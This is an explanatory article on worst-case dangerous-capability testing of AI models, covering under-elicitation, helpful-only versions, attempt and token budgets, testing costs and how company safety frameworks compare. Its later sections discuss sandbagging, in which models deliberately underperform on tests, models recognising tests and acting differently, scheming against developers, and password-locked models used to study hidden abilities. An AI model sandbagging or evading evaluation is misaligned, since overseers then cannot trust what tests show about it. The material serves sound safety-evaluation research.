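# Holding to worst-case AI capability testing when competitors test less strictly

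## What worst-case capability assessment is

Worst-case capability assessment is a way of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities by trying to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could, and treating a doubtful result as a sign of danger. AI companies use tests for dangerous abilities to decide how closely to guard a new model and whether to release it. Some of them test harder than others, and they differ over what to conclude from unclear results. A company that keeps to the stricter method while its competitors do not takes on burdens that they avoid.

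### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model can help a person do something seriously harmful, or how far it can get on its own. The simplest tests are exam questions, for instance on laboratory methods. In harder tests the model has to act, for example by trying to break into a simulated company network. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a task that resembles part of an attack.

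Developers can act on a score from such a test only once they have decided how much ability is too much. They set these limits as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, for example, is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The policies that contain such thresholds are called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, nine of which use capability thresholds. The most common dangers covered are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

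To judge whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, testers use stand-ins, such as questions about a difficult laboratory step, rather than asking novices to make a biological weapon. They pick a score at which they would start to worry. The assessment's reliability depends on how well the stand-in represents the real task and on whether the score reflects what the model can do.

Developers sometimes set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". Another is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions stop anyone from using that ability. Capability tests have to support the first claim, which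 is very demanding because "regardless" covers every prompt, every tool and every round of further training that anybody might try later.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, different tools or more attempts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the tester has brought out the model's best performance.

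Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out that best, by prompting, tools or further training. Here, *S* is the score the tester gets, and *C* is the score that the most capable relevant attacker could get from the same model on the same tasks. Leaving aside faulty scoring and leaked answers, the model can do at least as well as *S*. If *S* is above the cut-off, the tester has found the ability, but if *S* is below it, *C* may still be on either side. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves some of the real ability undiscovered, and the tester cannot see how much is missing.

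A model's measured capability can depend heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a problem in steps. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding. Without further training, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

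Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of success. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. One success is enough for an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked.

Repeating a weak test many times does not show what an attacker could get the model to do. If a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, ordinary statistics give 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3% with those prompts and tools. That estimate does not apply to an attacker who uses a better prompt.

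An invented example shows how this affects a verdict. A developer has forty hacking exercises and decides that a model is below its threshold if it solves fewer than twenty. A first team tests lightly, entering each exercise once into the version meant for the public, which refuses many such requests, and recording the answer. The model solves six, well below the threshold, and passes.

A second team takes a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. The model solves eleven exercises. With tools for running code and reading the error messages, it solves nineteen. With ten attempts at each exercise, it solves twenty-seven, well over the line. The first team made no arithmetic mistake and had no need to hide anything, but it stopped testing before it reached this result.

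Barnett and Thiergart do not rule out that a test could justify calling a model safe. For misuse by people, they allow that the tester need only find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. Worst-case elicitation therefore means testing with an effort at least as strong as the most capable relevant attacker or later user could manage. Developers have advantages here, including helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to train it specifically for the dangerous task.

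Those advantages disappear if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public or stolen, since attackers can then do the same. They are also hard to rely on against a state, because outsiders can only guess at its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think the approach fails completely for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found, or fail the tests on purpose.

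These are the views of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about AI risk, but many others agree with them about present methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. They write that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. Testers can reduce that bias by using helpful-only versions, tools and small changes to a model's internal workings, but the contributors conclude that established methods still cannot provide high-confidence assurance about worst-case risks. They add that some models can now recognise a test and behave differently in it.

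The word "high-confidence" matters in that conclusion, because the contributors do not claim that tests are worthless. Failing to find an ability after months of skilled effort is better evidence that it is absent than failing after an afternoon. OpenAI takes much the same position in a passage of its framework that METR reproduces, where it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Success is also limited evidence, because it proves an ability only at the test task, and a real network has defenders that the exercise may lack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test.

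### Effort and the benefit of the doubt

If testing cannot bring certainty, a developer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Its evidential standard is the amount and kind of testing it requires before accepting a claim about a model's capabilities, plus its rule for settling any remaining doubt. The two parts are easy to confuse because people who are strict about one tend to be strict about the other.

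If the second team in the forty-exercise example had run out of time when the model's score was nineteen, two developers could have reached opposite conclusions from the same effort and evidence. One would pass the model because nineteen is below the threshold of twenty. The other would note that the score rose from six to eleven to nineteen as the testing improved, see no reason for it to stop there, and treat the model as over the threshold until someone showed otherwise. They disagree about whether to assume a model is below the threshold when the testing leaves room for doubt.

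Some made-up probabilities help show how the two parts are related. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. Light testing would expose a dangerous model 40% of the time and strict testing 90% of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm by treating a model as dangerous when it isn't. If the model passes, what is the chance of a miss, meaning that the model is dangerous anyway?

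| | Light testing | Strict testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the test misses it | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Not dangerous, and passes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 0.18 ÷ 0.88, about 20% | 0.03 ÷ 0.73, about 4% |

More effort brings the remaining chance down from 20% to 4%, but the developer still has to decide what chance to accept. A company that requires less than 5% to rule out a threshold would accept the strict result and reject the light one. A company content with 25% would accept both, so it would have little reason to run the strict test.

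In reality nobody knows the detection rates, so developers state the rule in words, and small differences of wording can reverse the burden of proof. METR quotes Amazon's framework, under which the development team applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. On a literal reading, an unclear result leaves the model below the line. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR also quotes, the company had to demonstrate that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could *not* get sufficiently useful results from the model. On that wording an unclear result counts against the model. (Anthropic has since replaced this version; METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.)

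The standard of evidence for judging whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a weapon is also separate from the safeguards that follow. A company that tests very strictly and finds a dangerous ability might still safeguard it badly, and one that hardly tests but tightly restricts access to its model anyway could well be safer.

People most often confuse capability with safeguards when they consider refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists training a model to refuse among the ways of supporting a claim that it is not capable of serious harm. That seems like a mistake if the claim is meant to hold however people modify or use the system. As METR points out, someone may later find a prompt that gets around the refusals, and the model will still have the ability. A strict tester counts refusal as a safeguard and measures what the model can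 do when it doesn't refuse.

### Who pays, and who can tell

A developer that holds itself to a stricter standard of evidence than its competitors do, a policy one might call unilateral conservatism, pays for the computing power its extra tests use and may release its model later. If it publishes its results, its model may look more dangerous than a rival's that nobody examined as closely, which can damage the developer's reputation.

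The developer gets only part of the benefit of worst-case testing. If the testing catches a model that would have helped someone spread a disease, most of the people protected are not the developer's customers. Its competitors also benefit, since a disaster involving one company's model would bring suspicion on all of them. But a rival may release an equally capable model after less strict tests, and an attacker can use that model instead, so the value of one company's strict testing depends partly on what the others do.

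Customers, investors and governments mostly can't recognise and reward the careful company. In the invented example, either team could have stopped below twenty and published the same statement, that the model did not reach the threshold. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Companies also can't simply publish everything. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many of the details an outsider would need are confidential, often for good reason, and interpreting them takes expertise.

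Published frameworks help less than one would hope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 50% on how well it justifies that its testing matches the efforts of likely attackers. The text quoted from that framework matches the one published by G42, an Emirati technology company. The framework lists sensible methods, including prompt engineering and further training, but contains no evidence that together they match what an attacker would do.

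Specialists have the same difficulty. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against their developers. Outside reviewers compared it with the company's framework and its published documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they still could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

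Government testing does not necessarily make the standard public either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models by the beginning of August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part.

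## Setting the testing standard, and how far developers differ

A developer that wants to test for the worst case must first decide whose worst case to consider. It then chooses which version of the model to test, what tools and how many attempts to allow, when to stop, and how much margin to leave for methods that don't exist yet. Each choice has a lenient option and a strict one, and the lenient one is sometimes reasonable.

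The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body, which include several of the largest AI developers, do this testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one case at OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, the team trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the team had to make nearly all of the choices above and explained most of them.

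### Which attacker to match

Under the light option, the developer assumes the attacker is a novice who types requests into the public product and perhaps copies a trick from the internet to get around refusals. Under the strict option, it assumes the attacker is the best-equipped person or group that might plausibly want to do the harm and could get hold of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says the standard should be what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives.

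There is a good argument for assuming that the attacker is a novice, because some thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, are about novices. For those thresholds, a test in which a skilled engineer operates the model could measure the wrong thing. A developer that always assumed the attacker was a state intelligence agency would also find it very hard to rule anything out, and its tests would no longer distinguish between models.

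But once a skilled person has removed the refusals from a downloadable model and shared it, anyone can use it, including novices. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. So the relevant attacker may be the most skilled person willing to share a modified model.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It also assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, which makes sense because anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

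Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares labour and skill to judge whether a developer's testers are as good as the attacker it has in mind. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't outdo everyone who experiments with open models in public, but they can read whatever those people publish and so keep pace with terrorists who read the same things.

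### Which version of the model to test

Testing the released version takes the least effort, covers the model customers will use, and shows whether its refusals work. But it can completely fail to measure capability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the experts.

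A helpful-only version avoids this problem. Wallace and colleagues made theirs by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping such versions for testing, arguing that even people with few resources can often reach the hidden abilities through jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) or basic further training. The developer needs to make only one helpful-only model, since it can be used to test for every kind of dangerous ability.

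The strictest option is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself. This is hard to avoid when the weights are public. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, outside attackers can't either unless the weights leak, so testing a helpful-only version may be enough. The main reason to fine-tune a closed model is the worry that it is hiding some of its capabilities.

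Developers also have to decide how finished the model should be when they test it. Training often continues until shortly before release, so waiting for the final version leaves only the last few days for testing. Some developers are trying to test an earlier snapshot and then check automatically that later changes stay within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative guesses about how much the model's abilities might still change.

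### Tools, attempts and computing power

In a light test, the model gets one attempt, no tools and a small token budget (a limit on how much text it may produce while working on a problem). Simple, identical conditions make it easier to compare two models, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them, so a strict test gives the model whatever resources the chosen attacker would have.

Strict testing doesn't require using every known method in every test, as the gpt-oss experiment shows. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help on biology questions. But testers can find out which methods matter only by trying them.

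The number of attempts a test should allow the model depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking exercises at least once. A well-funded group may be able to afford that many if it is searching published code for flaws on its own computers, where nobody notices the failures. Somebody trying to stay hidden inside a live network would probably be caught long before the 367th try. A developer worried about both attackers therefore needs to test with two different attempt limits, both higher than one.

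### When to stop, and what margin to leave

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing in stages. A developer can begin with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with an older one it has already cleared. If the new model might be close to a threshold, the developer goes on to a bottleneck assessment, which tests a skill that experts think stands between a would-be attacker and serious harm. A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of an attack, often as an uplift study. Comparisons take days, and bottleneck tests of a worrying model take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings are odd.

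Stopping after the comparison requires little testing, and it seems fine for a model that is plainly weaker than last year's. But it depends entirely on the earlier verdict being right. If the team that cleared the old model under-elicited it, the mistake carries over to the new one. The comparison is also less informative near a threshold, because a small gain on a benchmark may reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability. The Forum accepts that developers may therefore test more models than they need to, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

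In a deeper test, a lax developer stops when the launch date arrives and the score is still below the cut-off. A strict developer would continue until its effort matched the chosen attacker's and several quite different methods had stopped raising the score. In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues tried training gpt-oss on worked solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, and they report that none of their extra methods added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence that the model was near its limit with methods of that kind, but weaker evidence about what it could do with the more elaborate scaffolds that other researchers had found helpful, which the team did not build.

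Developers can make it harder to stop testing at a convenient moment by writing down the test plan in advance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this discourages developers from adjusting the criteria afterwards, but that testers often discover a test's flaws only while running it. A developer could reasonably let testers make a test harder halfway through but require a written reason for making it easier. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason to continue testing, because the set-up may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

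Even a thorough test goes out of date, because people find better prompts and tools after a release, often quickly. The Forum suggests leaving a buffer below the threshold or giving each result an expiry date. Take again the invented set of forty hacking exercises with a cut-off of twenty. Suppose better tools had let the developer's previous model solve four more exercises within six months of its release. The developer could lower the cut-off to sixteen, or keep it at twenty and test again every few months. The argument against any margin is that nobody can forecast these gains well, and a generous buffer will cause false alarms.

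Retesting, when possible, is better than relying on the original margin because it measures a model's capabilities rather than forecasting them. Redwood Research points out that it works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond. Once the weights are public, the original margin has to cover every improvement anyone ever makes, and Redwood doubts that a developer can match the efforts of the whole machine-learning research community.

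### What a low score takes for granted

Even if the testers are better than any likely attacker, a low score can still mislead if the model does worse in the test than it would in real use. The model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly to look safe. It might still be somewhat reluctant to do harm despite its helpful-only training. Or it might imitate what a person would write when asked to do the task, without trying to find the most effective way to do it.

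Redwood Research examines two methods of dealing with this. The first is just to prompt a helpful-only model. The argument for it holds only if the developer has thought of the ways the model might underperform, the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the ones that remain are unlikely.

Whether training removes a model's habit of holding back depends on how widely the habit appears. A general reluctance to do harm will appear in many situations, so mixing a few dangerous tasks into the training should remove it. A model that held back only on the few tests that decide its release would not hold back during that training, so the training would not remove the habit.

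A developer can look for signs that a model isn't sandbagging. The model may be unable to come up with a strategy for sandbagging when asked. Its scores may fit the trend from earlier models, or it may do well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as models normally do. These signs are useful for familiar skills but much less so for unfamiliar ones, such as manipulating its own internal workings to fool a detector, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

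When Redwood published this analysis, its author thought that the models of the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way, so prompting was enough. That conclusion looks less safe now that some models can recognise a test, as the Singapore Consensus notes. This ability does not prove that a model is sandbagging, but it removes one reason for dismissing the possibility.

The alternative is capability-specific fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on one set of dangerous tasks and then tests it on another. This works only if a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, since otherwise the training has nothing to correct. Holding back must also lower the model's reward during training, and the training must then remove the behavior.

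Redwood gives an example in which the first assumption fails. A developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. One of the test tasks is collusion with another model. If the model holds back only on collusion, training on the five tasks in the training set won't reveal it. The developer might respond by training on collusion directly, but then a high score could mean that the training taught the model a new skill.

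The reward can fail too, when people can't recognise the model's best work or demonstrate it themselves. Training a model to copy human experts might make it worse, because AI agents do not always work as people do. On one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results, so it doesn't need demonstrations. But it can't reinforce strategies the model never tries, and a model could avoid the ones that would earn the reward.

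"Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and Redwood expects a small number of examples to teach it, much as a small number is enough to remove refusals. Researchers can also check their methods by building a model that deliberately underperforms unless it sees a password, then testing whether fine-tuning recovers the hidden ability without the password. Success is encouraging, but a model that underperforms for its own reasons may not resemble one built to do so.

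Redwood claims that elicitation can give an upper bound, but only for a named attacker under fixed conditions, and only if the assumptions hold. For misuse by people, that is close to what Barnett and Thiergart allow. Redwood disagrees with them about models that act on their own, where it thinks a developer may be able to defend the assumptions, at least for a while. For the near term, Redwood accepts approximations as long as companies state them plainly and give good reasons for them.

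### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

The gpt-oss experiment combined the two methods Redwood describes. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then trained separate copies on biology questions and hacking exercises. They compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

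The trained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the others. It could not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The extra training made little difference in hacking, where the model stayed below o3 and solved none of the simulated networks without hints.

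OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level in either area, even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

These findings are better evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download than that the model was below the threshold in absolute terms. OpenAI did not give the rival open models any special training or the same tools, which understates their abilities and overstates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI still found that it added little, which makes that conclusion more believable. On the absolute question, however, any shortfall in the testing helps the company's case. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that an attacker could put back biological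 knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o3 also settles this question only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly.

METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside and produced 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. The review was a real but limited check on OpenAI's choices, because the company set the guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get the company's approval before publishing its account.

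OpenAI set a strict standard compared with testing only the released model. It tested what a well-funded, skilled attacker could do, using its best training methods. It did not use the most elaborate tools, so a more determined team might have got higher scores.

### How far the published standards differ

Most companies say much less about how hard they test. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion is whether testing matches attackers' effort, and a framework can earn credit for it by providing for tests of helpful-only or specially fine-tuned versions. Other criteria cover improvements after a test and how often the company will test again. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject with important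 gaps, and 90% means its coverage is comprehensive.

| Framework | Matching attackers' effort | Allowing for later improvements | How often to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
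| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Developers differ widely in how well they account for attackers' effort. Their ratings range from near the top of the scale down to those of five companies that don't raise the subject. OpenAI's framework describes several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft accept in their frameworks that testing should match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no figures for how much effort this takes.

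No company is strict about every aspect of testing. OpenAI scores highest on testing effort but zero on frequency. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but it doesn't specify in its framework how much effort it will put into the tests, so it could keep that promise by repeating a weak test.

The scores depend on judgment, and they measure whether a company describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

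Frameworks only state intentions, so what companies report after testing matters too. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch scorecard of AI companies, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that their models often seem to perform well on the tests, especially in biology and hacking, but the companies usually don't explain why those results mean that the model is safe. He adds that they under-elicit their models and share too little for outsiders to judge how badly. Two of the three companies are among the top scorers on matching attackers' effort, so a company with a good framework can evidently still be criticised for weak testing.

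His two complaints need different evidence. A reader can see from a company's report that an explanation is missing, and a company could leave one out even after months of excellent testing. The gpt-oss paper does include an explanation. The trained model beat the experts on the written biology questions, which looks alarming, but the paper still places it below "High", citing its trouble with laboratory procedures and its scores relative to o3. Readers who find those reasons unconvincing can dispute them.

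Showing that a company under-elicited its model requires getting better performance from the same model, or at least identifying an obvious method the testers left out. A thin report isn't enough. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing, despite having committed to share its results. Breaking that commitment is a fair reason to trust the company less, but it doesn't show how rigorously xAI tested.

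Reporting has remained patchy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such evaluations, and still found areas where developers disclosed little. A more recent post by Redwood Research makes a related criticism of companies' risk reports and system cards (the reports they publish with new models). The author argues that tests of whether a model would work against its developer, including tests of its ability to act unnoticed, are less reliable than the companies claim, because models probably recognise the tests, may be deliberately underperforming, and plausibly have not had their full ability brought out. On the author's reading, METR broadly agrees with the companies about reliability, though with more uncertainty.

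Evaluation reports could easily clear up some of the confusion by stating the level and type of access that testers had to the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports leave this out. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer.

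## Budgeting the extra compute and time

A developer that adopts a strict testing standard needs computing power, staff and time to meet it. Computing power is the easiest to budget for, because the developer can work out how many attempts a claim requires and multiply by the price of an attempt.

### How many failures it takes

Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of succeeding each time it tries a task, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* failures and no successes can then ask how large *p* could be before so many failures become implausible. With the usual 5% cut-off, the answer comes from

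(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which gives the earlier figure of 3% after 100 failures. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

The costs below are based on illustrative prices of $10 for an ordinary attempt at a hacking exercise and $80 for a very long one. Testers have paid similar amounts.

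| Failures in a row on one task | 95% upper bound on success rate | Cost at $10 an attempt | Cost at $80 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | $300 | $2,400 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $240,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $300,000 | $2.4 million |

How low the bound needs to be depends on how many tries the attacker gets. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. If the developer makes only as many attempts as the attacker would, and they all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as the bound, which would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit an attacker with 100 tries to a 5% chance of success, the developer has to show that the success rate is below about 0.05%. That takes roughly 6,000 attempts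 that all fail, or 60 for each try the attacker makes.

Developers can reduce this number by learning more from each attempt than whether it passed or failed. If a break-in has thirty steps and the model never gets past the tenth, that is stronger evidence that it can't succeed than the same number of failures recorded without that detail. Developers can also pool tasks. With the invented set of forty hacking exercises, 75 attempts at each make 3,000 in total and cost $30,000 at $10 apiece. If the model never succeeds, its average success rate across the set is below about 0.1%. But its success rate on any one exercise could still be as high as 4%, because each was attempted only 75 times. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% on every exercise separately would cost $1.2 million.

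### Why more attempts do not cure a weak method

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the prompts, tools and token budget that the tester used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network, The Last Ones, that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

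A developer that allowed only 10 million tokens per attempt could have run the exercise 3,000 times, recorded 3,000 failures and put the success rate below 0.1%. That bound would hold for attempts of that length, but not for an attacker who let the model run three times as long. The same 30 billion tokens would cover 300 attempts of 100 million tokens each. If all 300 failed, the bound would be looser, at 1%, but the attempts would be much closer to what the attacker would do.

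The attempts also have to be independent and run properly. If a model misreads the instructions the same way every time, its thousandth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Faulty test software also reduces the evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the cost of testing, reports test environment errors in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks. If such errors ruined 40% of a developer's 3,000 attempts, only 1,800 would count as evidence, and the bound would be 0.17%.

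A developer with $30,000 to spend on one task should therefore split it between looking for the best set-up and testing it. It could try twenty combinations of prompts and tools, with fifty attempts at each, for $10,000, then spend the remaining $20,000 on 2,000 attempts with the best combination. If those all failed, the bound would be 0.15%, compared with 0.1% if all the money had gone into one set-up. That is a small loss in exchange for having looked for a better method.

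### What long tests cost

Until recently, testers could keep token budgets small without missing much, because models that hadn't solved a task early on tended to get stuck. In hacking tests, this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, in which recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

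At the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easy exercises and close to $100 for some of the hardest. These sums are small, but they add up because testing requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

The cost of longer attempts is harder to contain. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 27 points would take five more doublings, to 1.6 billion tokens, and an attempt that cost $10 at 50 million tokens would cost about $320.

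Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as attempts start to succeed, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an attack costs, but a worst-case tester may need a larger budget, since an attacker determined to break into one particular network may spend far more. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the model still solves harder tasks when given more tokens.

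For some models AISI hasn't reached that point. It gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks, and reports that performance was still rising at the limit. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* reports that the best attempt by an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, took about ten hours and $80 with the same limit. It adds that Mythos costs five times as much per token, so a similar attempt would cost about $400. A developer doesn't pay list prices to run its own model, but if its machines are fully booked, testing uses time that could have gone to serving customers.

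Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, the score of every model AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In hacking and software engineering, the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Testers therefore need larger budgets to find the limits of more capable models.

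Most other public cost figures come from ordinary benchmarks, not tests for dangerous abilities, but the work is similar, with an AI agent using tools over many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes a project that ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analyses the project's cost records, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of web tasks, gives costs for more recent models.

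| Benchmark | What one run covers | Reported cost of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | 50 software repairs | $163 median, $1,600 at most | Ndzomga |
| GAIA | 165 general-assistant tasks | $140 median, $2,829 at most | Ndzomga |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 web tasks | $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol, $386 with Claude Opus 5.5 | *WebArena-Pro* |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
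| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

MLE-Bench and PaperBench are expensive because the agents have to train models or run experiments, which takes specialised chips as well as tokens. Developers need similar tests if their safety frameworks have a threshold for automating AI research, as many do.

These prices are for one run. Running the whole $40,000 set eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeating the tests costs the same whether a company wants a dependable product and is checking that a model succeeds every time, or a tester is looking for danger and checking whether it ever succeeds.

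A company that reports only how much it spent on testing tells outsiders little about how well it brought out a model's abilities. On one web benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

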